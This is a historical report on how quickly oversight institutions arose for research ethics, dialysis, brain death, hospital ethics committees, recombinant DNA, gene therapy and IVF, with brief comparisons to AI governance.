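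The commission had more influence when the government needed an answer. Its May 1975 report on fetal research quickly became a proposed regulation because the department needed one. According to the Institute of Medicine, the department never responded to the commission's report on people in mental institutions.

The government did not apply one set of basic rules, the Common Rule, across its agencies until June 1991. The Congressional Research Service counts sixteen agencies that adopted it that year, and the National Academies counted eighteen by 2001.

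| Rule | Date | Who had to follow it | Time since the Nuremberg Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH group review | November 1953 | staff of one hospital | 6 years |
| Drug law's consent clause | October 1962 | anyone testing a new drug | 15 years |
| Public Health Service rule | February 1966 | institutions with its grants | 18½ years |
| Health department regulations | May 1974 | institutions with the department's money | almost 27 years |
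| National Research Act | July 1974 | institutions with Public Health Service grants | 27 years |
| Common Rule | June 1991 | institutions with money from sixteen agencies | almost 44 years |

America therefore took anywhere from 6 to 44 years to regulate research, depending on how the delay is measured. The trigger delays are much shorter, at two years each for the cancer injections and Tuskegee. For most of the 27 years between the code and the act, there was no scandal that Congress felt it had to answer. Beecher published his 22 examples eight years before the act, but they weren't enough on their own. *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017) describes his article as raising concerns without prompting immediate action. He had left out the researchers' names, whereas the reports on Tuskegee involved a specific place, a government agency and living victims.

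### Dialysis in Seattle

A dialysis machine filters the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed. Willem Kolff built the first one in the 1940s, but each session used up an artery and a vein, so patients soon ran out of places to connect the machine. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, fitted patients with a permanent tube that he could close between sessions. Kidney failure had been fatal, but patients could now live with it for years if they had regular use of a machine.

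Aulisio (2016) writes in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* that Scribner persuaded his hospital to create 17 outpatient dialysis places, and that candidates soon far outnumbered them. Doctors could rule out some people on medical grounds, but too many remained. Scribner recognised that medicine could not settle which of them should live, so he gave the decision to a committee of a surgeon and six lay people, including a minister, a housewife, a banker and a labour leader. The committee considered age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, education, occupation and "future potential".

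Scribner took a patient to a media convention in Atlantic City to publicise the treatment and the shortage, and journalists asked how he chose patients. The *New York Times* put the committee on its front page, and on 9 November 1962 *Life* ran a long article by Shana Alexander called "They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies". Critics called the committee the God Committee. They objected that its members were grading people by their worth to society, and that respectable citizens would favour people like themselves. In the committee's defence, someone had to choose, and a doctor who chose alone might have applied the same prejudices without telling anyone. A lottery would have avoided the grading, but it could have passed over a parent of small children in favour of someone with no dependants.

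The committee started work by 1962, so its capability delay was about two years. Its trigger was the shortage, which fits the harm category only loosely because the machine injured nobody, though the people the committee turned down would die. There was hardly any trigger delay, because the shortage began as soon as the treatment worked and one hospital could respond without asking Congress.

On 30 October 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, to nearly everyone with kidney failure. This came more than twelve years after Scribner's invention and almost ten years after the *Life* article, but a year after a more likely trigger, a November 1971 hearing at which a patient underwent dialysis in front of a House committee. The law paid for more treatment, so the Seattle committee's work became unnecessary and Congress never had to decide how to choose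 between patients.

Britain had the same machines but formed no such committee. According to the historian Robert Baker, the National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients, with little public argument (quoted in Luke Muehlhauser, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Open Philanthropy, 2017). A list of dialysis committees would leave Britain out, although its doctors also had to decide whom to treat. The shortage explains why somebody had to decide, but not why Seattle used a committee that a journalist could write about.

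### Heart transplants and the definition of death

On 3 December 1967 Christiaan Barnard, a surgeon in Cape Town, transplanted a human heart into a man who lived for another eighteen days. The donor was a young woman with fatal brain damage. The operation raised a problem about donors more sharply than kidney transplants had, since a person can give up one kidney and live. Doctors traditionally declared death when the heart and breathing stopped for good. But a mechanical ventilator can keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain will never work again, and if that patient is still alive, a surgeon who removes the heart kills them.

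On 5 August 1968, eight months after the operation, a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by Beecher published a guideline for when doctors could declare a patient dead. The patient had to be unresponsive, with no movement, no reflexes and no breathing without the machine. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would serve as confirmation. Doctors were to rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, and to repeat the tests after a day.

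Barnard may have hurried the committee along, but Beecher had suggested the project to Harvard's dean in October 1967, before the first heart transplant. Ventilators had raised the underlying problem even earlier, without any transplant. As Stevens recounts, in 1957 an international congress of anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII when they had to use ventilators and when they were allowed to stop. The Harvard report came eleven years later.

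The report gave two reasons for a new definition. Patients who would never recover were a burden on their families and hospitals, and the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs. The second reason made some people suspect that the committee had redefined death to suit transplant surgeons. But a patient who met the criteria had no prospect of waking up, whether or not their organs were wanted for transplant. Aulisio notes that brain death is now widely accepted in practice but still controversial among academics.

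Turning the guideline into law took much longer. Kansas passed the first brain-death statute in 1970, but other states adopted differing versions or none. In 1981 a federal commission published a model statute backed by the main legal and medical associations. It also published medical criteria with 56 co-authors. The Institute of Medicine thinks this removed an obstacle, because legislators had believed that the professionals couldn't agree. Brian and Cook-Deegan report that every state eventually adopted a statute based on this model. The guideline came eight months after the first transplant, the first state law over two years after it, and the model statute more than thirteen years after it.

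In early 1968, within months of Barnard's operation, Senator Walter Mondale proposed something broader, a national advisory commission on the ethical and social effects of biomedical advances, and held hearings. Barnard and Arthur Kornberg, a Nobel prizewinner who had worked out how cells copy DNA, told Congress that such a commission would obstruct medical progress. James Watson, by contrast, thought decisions about the new biology needed public discussion. The House of Representatives never took up the proposal.

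The closest equivalent to Mondale's commission was the National Commission, created in July 1974, six years and seven months after the transplant. But Tuskegee prompted it, and its main job was research ethics. It covered Mondale's subject only in a single "special study", which it largely handed to a contractor. The 568-page study came out in 1978, and Brian and Cook-Deegan call it "barely coherent". Among other things, it recommended an advisory commission to anticipate the effects of new research, roughly what Mondale had asked for ten years earlier.

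The National Heart Institute, part of NIH, had more success with a smaller body, a panel on artificial hearts. In 1973 the panel issued what the Institute of Medicine calls the first major government report on the ethics of a new technology. An agency head could appoint a panel on his own authority, but Mondale needed approval from both houses of Congress.

A surprising success therefore prompted doctors and officials with existing authority to act, but not Congress. Focusing-event theory can explain why. The transplant had alarmed people, but there was no identifiable group of victims, and the best-known experts were telling Congress to leave the matter alone. After Tuskegee, it was hard to argue that doctors should be left to supervise themselves.

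### How bioethics became a profession

Meanwhile, some people had begun to study these questions full time. The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center near New York in 1969, with a loan from Callahan's mother. They turned down any link with a university and at first refused corporate money in order to stay independent. By the end of the first year, they had grants from the Rockefeller Foundation, two private donors and a federal agency for the humanities. Stevens writes that the centre doubled its budget every year until 1974 and was spending $1 million a year by 1977.

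In 1971 the Kennedy family's foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University in Washington. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Some of its early staff worked on the *Belmont Report* and on *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which became the field's standard textbook.

Both institutes were running before Tuskegee became public, so that scandal can't have created the field. Stevens also doubts that earlier scandals did, and warns against assuming that whatever came first was the cause. She points instead to worries within science and medicine. For instance, geneticists at a 1963 conference compared themselves with the physicists who had built the atomic bomb, and argued that they had a duty to tell the public what their work might lead to.

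Muehlhauser, relying largely on Baker, puts more weight on doctors' neglect of medical ethics. Heart transplants and dialysis were as disruptive in Europe as in the United States, so they can't explain why bioethics began as an American profession. Baker attributes this to the American Medical Association, which from 1903 until the 1970s left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles for himself. When courts and officials wanted an authority on medical ethics, organised medicine had little to offer, and philosophers, theologians and lawyers took on that role. European medical associations had kept their authority and could negotiate with governments directly. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent did, and the available textbooks were by bioethicists.

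This comparison is more informative than a list of American scandals because the technology was roughly the same in both countries. But the countries differed in more than the medical association's silence. Britain also had a national health service that could ration treatment without announcing it, and American patients were more willing to go to court.

Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent between $10 million and $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The higher figure is about 1.3 percent of NIH's budget for 1970 alone, which Frankel puts at $1.5 billion. The money paid for things such as staff, workshops, fellowships and a journal. Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without it, but he says this is hard to know. He read a few of the main histories and interviewed none of the funders,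 and he warns that his summary might be substantially wrong.

He chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI as he saw it in 2016. Money and institutes can evidently prepare people before a government needs them, since there were already scholars for the National Commission to employ when Congress created it. But according to Baker, the bioethicists gained their influence because the existing experts had left the subject alone. If AI companies employ their own ethicists and safety researchers, outsiders might have less opportunity to gain similar influence.

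Stevens is less admiring of the work this money funded. In the 1950s and 1960s, critics of science had asked who controlled research and whose interests it served. She argues that bioethics turned those political questions into ethical ones that officials could manage with guidelines, and so helped the public accept troubling technologies. Funders encouraged this approach. In 1971 a contact at the health department told the Hastings Center that administrators wouldn't be very interested in work that analysed problems without resolving them.

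### Ethics committees in hospitals

In 1975 an American court took up the questions that anaesthetists had put to the Pope. Karen Quinlan, who was 21, had lost consciousness after a drug overdose and was in a vegetative state on a ventilator. Her parents asked her doctors to remove it, but the doctors refused. In March 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for the parents. It held that the ventilator could be withdrawn without legal liability if her doctors and a hospital "ethics committee" agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of recovering consciousness. The committee's task was therefore to make a medical prediction, despite its name.

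Few hospitals had such a committee, even years later. *Hospital Ethics Committees* (Youngner, Jackson and colleagues, 1983) reports a telephone survey of random samples of 400 hospitals with more than 200 beds and 202 smaller ones. The survey counted only committees that could take part in a decision about life support before it was made. Of 25 apparent committees, 17 qualified, all in the larger hospitals. This meant that 4.3 percent of the large hospitals had one, or about 1 percent of all American hospitals after weighting for the many small ones. Each committee reviewed an average of one case a year. Physicians made up 57 percent of the members, and only a quarter of the committees let patients ask for a meeting.

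Later surveys found very rapid growth:

| Survey | Year | Hospitals with a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Youngner and colleagues | published 1983 | about 1% |
| American Hospital Association | 1983 | 26% |
| American Hospital Association | 1985 | 60% |
| McGee and colleagues | 1998 | over 90% |
| Danis and colleagues | published 2021 | 97% (any ethics programme) |

The first two figures, 1 percent and 26 percent, can't be measuring the same thing. Hoffmann and Tarzian's *The role and legal status of health care ethics committees* reports the hospital association's numbers, which are shares of the hospitals that responded. Allowing for sampling error in the telephone survey, the true share might have been 2 or 3 percent rather than 1, but nowhere near 26. The association probably counted committees that only wrote policies or taught staff, and hospitals with a committee may have been more likely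 to reply. In the association's surveys alone, the share rose very fast, from 26 to 60 percent in two years. The common claim that committees spread from 1 percent of hospitals to 60 percent in a few years combines the telephone survey's figure with the association's.

*Today's Ethics Committees Face Varied Issues* (Lappetito and Thompson, 1993), a survey of Catholic hospitals, also supports this timing. It found that 92 percent had an ethics committee, and 62 percent said theirs was formed between 1983 and 1989.

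Quinlan's case prompted committees mainly in New Jersey, her own state. Youngner and colleagues found 17 committees, seven of them in New Jersey. The court's decision had prompted five of those seven but only one of the ten elsewhere. The national surge came after a different dispute. In 1982 a baby with Down syndrome died in Indiana after the parents refused surgery, and the Reagan administration responded to this "Baby Doe" case with rules that threatened hospitals with federal investigation. Associations of paediatricians and hospitals recommended ethics committees as an alternative, and a presidential commission endorsed committees in 1983. If Baby Doe was the trigger, the delay was about three years, and hospitals acted partly to keep the government out.

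Aulisio emphasises a more general need. Technology had created previously unthinkable choices that medicine alone couldn't settle, and people with different values had to make them quickly. All of this was already true in Seattle in 1962, so it doesn't explain why hospitals waited until the 1980s. Measured from the anaesthetists' question of 1957, committees took 28 years to reach most hospitals.

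Legal and accreditation requirements came last. Maryland required hospitals to have ethics committees from 1987, and in 1992 the main accreditor of American hospitals began requiring them to have some means of dealing with ethical problems. By then most hospitals already had a committee. *Successes and Failures of Hospital Ethics Committees*, by McGee, Spanogle and Penny, put the share at over 90 percent in 1998.

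The most recent national survey, *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021), used a looser definition, counting any official body or person that provided services such as ethics education or policy advice. It sampled 600 general hospitals, of which 462 took part, and estimated that 97 percent of hospitals had such a body or person. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds most often said their greatest challenge was that too few people used the service.

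## Recombinant DNA and gene therapy

Molecular biologists had detailed national safety rules three years after they learned to copy spliced DNA in bacteria, and they paused some of their own experiments during that time. American hospitals had taken almost thirty years to set up committees to consider the questions that anaesthetists had put to the Pope.

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined in a laboratory from two sources, often two species. The usual method starts with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries alongside its chromosome. An enzyme cuts the ring open, and the same enzyme cuts a piece out of another organism's DNA. The cuts leave "sticky" ends that fit each other, so the piece can join the ring. The scientist then puts the ring into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. Biologists wanted to use this method to study single genes and eventually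 to make medicines. But the bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, and many strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

### A warning before the capability

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Yi (2025) traces the first alarm to the work of Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined the project in December 1970 and proposed putting the spliced DNA into bacteria. She described the plan at a workshop the following summer. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, then telephoned Berg to object to putting a tumour virus into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. In the history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), a former director of NIH, dates the call to 28 June 1971.

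Millions of people had already been exposed to SV40 by accident, because manufacturers grew early polio vaccine in monkey cells and some batches contained the virus. Researchers had found no rise in cancer among these people but had not studied them thoroughly.

Berg consulted colleagues and decided that autumn not to put the DNA into *E. coli*. His group spliced SV40 to bacterial DNA in 1972 but went no further. Pollack's private warning thus stopped the experiment before it started, while Peter Buxtun's private warnings about Tuskegee achieved nothing for almost six years. Pollack had the advantage of speaking directly to the person who could cancel the experiment.

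Berg also helped arrange a conference on tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in January 1973. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no case of a laboratory virus causing cancer in a person. They still disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale argued that progress against cancer might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson replied that the dead might have no connection to the research.

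Meanwhile, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to splice DNA. They joined two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic, and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, where someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards. Two of them, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the request as a letter, which *Science* published in September.

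### The Berg letter

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. By then he was receiving requests for plasmids from scientists who planned the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," he told a reporter for Time's *Doomsday*. He and six colleagues met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974 and decided in a day to ask for a moratorium.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. They announced the request on 18 July, and *Science* published their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, on 26 July. The first type was making plasmids that would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins. The second was linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. They reasoned that *E. coli* exchanges genes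 with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a dangerous piece of DNA might spread unpredictably. They acknowledged that they were judging potential risks with few data.

The eleven signatories included Boyer, Cohen and Watson, who could have done the work they were asking their competitors to stop. The signatories also advised caution with other animal DNA and asked for an international meeting and an NIH advisory committee. NIH set up the committee in October 1974, less than three months later.

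Participants at the 1973 Gordon Conference asked only for a committee. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* wrongly dates the call for a moratorium to that conference, which makes the pause seem to have come a year sooner than it did.

Scientists everywhere seem to have respected the moratorium, although nobody could enforce it. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for an institute that works on risks from advanced AI, Grace (2015) found no breach. However, the request was modest, since most recombinant DNA work could continue and the pause was due for review within months. Grace reports that Berg's group kept the list of paused experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

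### Asilomar, February 1975

Berg chose the participants for the second Asilomar conference, which ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 came from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries, and nearly all were molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by telling the participants that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

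Agreement looked unlikely for most of the week. Watson, who had helped to start the moratorium, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. When one working group presented a long list of precautions, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, urged his colleagues to breed bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which would make many experiments safer without requiring expensive buildings. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers gave the scientists another reason to reach an agreement. Roger Dworkin explained how an injured worker might sue them, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up controlling their research.

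The organisers spent that night writing a statement, and the next morning all but four or five people voted for it. Cohen voted against it, protesting that he could not support something without seeing the wording. At its first meeting, on 28 February, NIH's new committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### How the guidelines matched containment to hazard

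*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, workers would follow ordinary laboratory hygiene, such as not eating at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind airlocks and shower before leaving. A few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, were too dangerous even for the highest level.

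NIH spent sixteen months turning the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines. Donald Fredrickson had barely heard of the enzymes used to cut DNA when he became NIH director in 1975. He recalled in *Recombinant DNA and Genetic Experimentation* that many people resented his decision to discuss the draft in public, which no law required. NIH (1976) released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

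*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two scales of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated building or suite designed for maximum containment. P3 laboratories had safety cabinets and lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that any air would leak in. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely establishes itself in the gut. An EK2 strain had to be so weak that the spliced DNA had less than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. EK3 meant an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

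Every experiment needed a level on both scales. These were the main requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and puts the mixed fragments into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 with EK2 |
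| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

Primate DNA required the strictest containment because it was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. DNA from bacteria that already swapped genes with *E. coli* required the least, because the experiment was unlikely to produce a combination that didn't already exist in nature. A stricter level of physical containment (P1 to P4) could also make up for a weaker level of biological containment (EK1 to EK3), and vice versa. A scientist who purified a single harmless bird gene to 99 percent could drop one step on either scale, from P3 with EK2 to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so shotgun experiments with adult primate tissue were possible only in the few P4 laboratories.

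The rules rested on guesses about the hazards, an obvious weakness that the Asilomar organisers admitted. They and NIH therefore set strict requirements and planned to revise them. In January 1979, after experiments had caused no harm, NIH relaxed the rules for *E. coli*. Those who argue for waiting would expect early rules to be relaxed later, but the people who wrote these rules also intended that.

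NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding. An applicant had to estimate the hazards and describe the containment, and a biohazard committee at the university could certify that the facilities were adequate. The scientists who judged the application for NIH then reviewed the safety plan and referred disputes to NIH's advisory committee or staff. The guidelines were therefore binding on anyone with an NIH grant or contract, but only advisory for everyone else. Fredrickson preferred this to a statute because NIH could revise guidelines as the science changed. The Public Health Service had set a precedent ten years earlier by making grants for research on people conditional on committee review.

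### Why it was possible to act so quickly

Scientists with a great deal of authority raised this alarm about their own work. Three of the five organisers of Asilomar later won Nobel prizes. Congress didn't need to learn of the problem from a newspaper, and the people proposing restrictions knew exactly which experiments the restrictions would stop.

The field was also small. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that this made voluntary agreement easier, and that fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today. NIH paid for most of the research, so almost every American laboratory in the field had a reason to comply. But the moratorium held without any threat to withdraw grants, so social pressure probably mattered more there. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have had to publish the results in front of colleagues who had kept it.

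Fear of outside control was another incentive. Grace concludes that many participants wanted to show they could regulate themselves before Congress regulated them. That fear could also have led them to appear more confident than they were. When members of one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers would not publish the minority view at length.

Companies had little at stake in 1974, which made it easier to agree on a pause. Berg believed that the prospect of profitable products later made people lose interest in banning the research.

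Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND, emphasises that the small recombinant DNA community broadly agreed on which hazards mattered. It kept the discussion technical, and two trusted bodies, the National Academy and NIH, could turn its views into rules. He sees some of this in AI, where developers often point out the dangers themselves, but he finds no comparable agreement about what those dangers are. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and he observes that even many of its signatories ignored it. He expects any such moratorium to fail unless a consensus develops, perhaps after an alarming incident. AI also has no equivalent of NIH, since the companies that build frontier models largely pay for the work themselves.

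Grace compared the two fields in 2015 and found that far fewer eminent scientists were leading efforts on AI risk. That difference has since narrowed. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, co-wrote a 2023 paper on managing AI risks that Vermeer cites. The other main difference Grace found was timing. The scientists at Asilomar were dealing with experiments they could do that year, whereas much work on AI risk in 2015 concerned systems that the researchers expected to be at least fifteen years away.

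Vermeer also classifies recombinant DNA as a technology that biologists at the time of Asilomar saw as having no military uses. This is doubtful, because one of the conference's working groups warned of military applications and wanted a treaty to ban them. The organisers kept the subject off the agenda. The conference still became a model for other fields, and AI researchers wrote a set of principles at the same place in 2017.

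### The critics, Cambridge and Congress

The organisers excluded the ethics of altering human genes, as well as weapons. They also invited few specialists in public health or the environment, although they were trying to estimate how bacteria might spread. An activist group, Science for the People, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists couldn't regulate this work wisely on their own, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. Some molecular biologists helped write the letter. Participants received copies on the third day but never formally discussed it.

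Critics also had reason to doubt the scientists' judgement of risk. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack thought he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work.

Baltimore shared Berg's view that the conference succeeded because its agenda was narrow. Their argument is a good defence of the containment rules, which the participants were competent to write, but it doesn't explain who should have decided the questions they left out. Berg also thought the journalists' presence kept the conference from looking like a secret deal. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH was now regulating the same research it paid for.

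The public still got a say, starting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. The city council held heated hearings in the summer of 1976 (1977, according to the National Library of Medicine), just as NIH released its guidelines. The council halted the riskier experiments and set up a review board of mostly nonscientists. The board decided that the research could continue under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and in February 1977 the city made this law for every laboratory in Cambridge, whoever funded it.

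Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and none became law. The first and mildest, which Fredrickson's staff drafted, would have replaced local rules with temporary federal ones. More ambitious bills soon superseded it. Some members wanted strong penalties, while others trusted the scientists or preferred to leave the matter to towns and states. As with heart transplants, there was widespread alarm but there were no victims. The case for a law also weakened in 1977, when specialists at a meeting concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous.

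In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, added lay members to NIH's advisory committee and had one of them chair it. Fredrickson at first feared that they wouldn't understand the science, but he came to think they had helped calm the controversy.

Without a statute, private companies remained largely outside the rules. A committee of federal agencies had agreed to apply the guidelines to all research the agencies funded, but this left out work without federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982). One proposal was to use NIH's patent agreements with universities to bind companies that wanted the universities' inventions. Fredrickson (1978), in *Statement on Donald S. Fredrickson*, told a Senate subcommittee that most commentators supported this but several considered it makeshift.

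Accounts differ on whether companies had to follow the guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine, federal agencies used their existing powers to compel the few private laboratories to comply. Grace found that companies were never obliged to comply but did so voluntarily, often more carefully than universities, because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to be careful. Both accounts suggest that compliance was good, but it is hard to be sure because a company that broke the rules had little reason to tell anyone.

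### The delays for recombinant DNA

By this report's definitions, Boyer's talk in June 1973 is both the capability date and a trigger involving public surprise rather than harm. Counting from Pollack's telephone call, an earlier possible trigger, adds two years to every delay.

| Institution | Date | Time from Boyer's talk | Time from Pollack's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg's committee first meets | April 1974 | 10 months | 2 years 10 months |
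| Call for a moratorium | July 1974 | 13 months | 3 years |
| NIH advisory committee | October 1974 | 16 months | 3 years 3 months |
| Interim rules for federally supported laboratories | February 1975 | 20 months | 3 years 8 months |
| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | 3 years | 5 years |
| Cambridge ordinance | February 1977 | 3 years 8 months | 5 years 7 months |
| Federal statute | none | no end | no end |

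Boyer's talk is a better starting point than Pollack's warning for measuring how fast institutions formed, because Pollack's warning was about a single experiment, which Berg cancelled. The quickest steps were an advisory committee and a voluntary pause that scientists arranged among themselves to deal with technical risks, as Jasanoff and Hurlbut's critique predicts.

### Gene therapy before and after its first death

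The organisers of Asilomar had left out the alteration of human genes, but a doctor soon tried it. Gene therapy aims to treat a disease by giving some of the patient's cells a working copy of a gene. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two young women with beta-thalassaemia, an inherited and often fatal anaemia. He removed some of their bone marrow, exposed it to DNA containing the gene they needed, and returned it to them. He did this in Jerusalem and Naples without approval from his own university's review board, which rejected his application the same month. The treatment had no clear effect, good or bad.

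Cline had NIH grants, so he had to follow both the rules on human research and the guidelines on recombinant DNA. NIH withdrew some of his funding in 1981, and he had to resign as head of his department's cancer division. The conditions on his funding let NIH punish him for something he had done abroad, but not stop him beforehand, because a review board only sees the experiments that researchers submit.

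A national inquiry was already on the way. In June 1980 the leaders of three Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations had written to President Carter to warn of the dangers of genetic engineering. Brian and Cook-Deegan describe how he passed their letter to his advisory commission on medical ethics, which published *Splicing Life* in November 1982. The commission saw changing the cells of one patient as similar to other new treatments, but considered changes that the patient's children would inherit a much more serious step. The religious leaders' warning prompted the report, although Cline gave the commissioners a real case to consider.

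Brian and Cook-Deegan call *Splicing Life* the basis for NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The committee was already eight years old when the report appeared, so the report could have influenced only its move into human gene therapy. In 1985 the committee adopted its "Points to Consider", a list of questions for researchers to answer before treating anyone. These included what the animal tests had shown, how the researchers would choose patients and how they would explain the risks. The committee would not consider proposals for inheritable changes.

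The first approved treatment began on 14 September 1990, when doctors at NIH treated a four-year-old girl whose immune system lacked an essential enzyme. They took out some of her white blood cells, added the missing gene and returned them. The advisory committee had debated the plan in public and the FDA had approved it, without an emergency exemption or a hurried review. She did well, but she continued to take the enzyme as a drug, so it was hard to tell how much the gene had helped.

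As trials multiplied, people who wanted faster treatments began to see double review as an obstacle. In July 1994 a national task force on AIDS drugs met to discuss barriers to drug discovery, and the meeting led to a combined review procedure (Federal Register, 1995). In 1996 NIH proposed a further overhaul of its role (Federal Register, 1996). By the end of 1997 the advisory committee could no longer approve individual trials, though it could still discuss unusual ones in public. Approval was now up to local review boards and the FDA, which kept much of its information confidential.

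Jesse Gelsinger died on 17 September 1999, four days after receiving an experimental gene treatment at the University of Pennsylvania. He was 18 and had a liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs. He had volunteered for a safety trial that was not expected to help him. The researchers used a weakened cold virus to carry the gene into his liver, and his immune system reacted violently.

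Federal investigators found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. Gelsinger's blood ammonia was above the trial's limit just before treatment. The trial's leading scientist had founded a company with an interest in the results, and the university owned shares in it.

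The reporting problem went far beyond Pennsylvania. NIH required researchers to report serious problems in their patients immediately, but researchers using this type of virus had done so for only 39 of the 691 they recorded. The reviewers had asked the right questions before the trials began but had no reliable way to learn what happened afterwards.

| Response | Date | Trigger | Time from trigger | Time from first approved treatment |
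|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Splicing Life* | November 1982 | religious leaders' letter, June 1980 | 2 years 5 months | almost 8 years before |
| Points to Consider | 1985 | Cline's treatments, July 1980 | about 5 years | about 5 years before |
| Federal plan for closer monitoring of trials | March 2000 | Gelsinger's death, September 1999 | 6 months | 9½ years after |
| New federal office for protecting research subjects | June 2000 | Gelsinger's death, September 1999 | 9 months | almost 10 years after |

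The Points to Consider have a negative capability delay because the field already had an oversight committee and the technology developed slowly. Scientists needed most of the 1980s to find a dependable way to get genes into human cells, which gave the committee time to prepare. The office created in June 2000 replaced one inside NIH and reported to the health department instead, so NIH no longer oversaw the protection of people in research it funded. Officials had been considering the move before Gelsinger died, which helps explain how they completed it in nine months.

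## In vitro fertilisation in four countries

NIH could regulate gene therapy because researchers wanted its grants. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) developed in the United States without federal money, and no national body there has licensed it. Britain, Germany and the Australian state of Victoria all passed laws on it. All four places had the technology within a few years of each other, so the timing of its arrival cannot explain the difference.

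In IVF, a doctor collects eggs from a woman's ovaries, laboratory staff fertilise them with sperm in a dish, and the doctor transfers one or more of the embryos to her womb. Doctors developed it mainly for women with blocked fallopian tubes. It also gave researchers a supply of human embryos, and the longest political fights were about experiments on embryos rather than treating infertility.

### Which date to count from

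Robert Edwards, a geneticist at Cambridge, spent much of the 1960s trying to fertilise human eggs in the laboratory. Sperm can't fertilise an egg until they complete a final stage of maturation, which normally happens inside the woman's body. In 1968 a Cambridge graduate student, Barry Bavister, found that hamster sperm did better in a more alkaline fluid. Edwards tried this with human sperm, and he, Bavister and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe published the results in February 1969. *Robert Edwards*, a study of his early career, reports that of 56 eggs, 34 matured and 18 showed some sign of fertilisation, but only two had the two nuclei expected in a normally fertilised egg. According to *Species Choice and Model Use*, a history of research on human development, Edwards and Steptoe reported blastocysts, embryos about five days old, in 1971.

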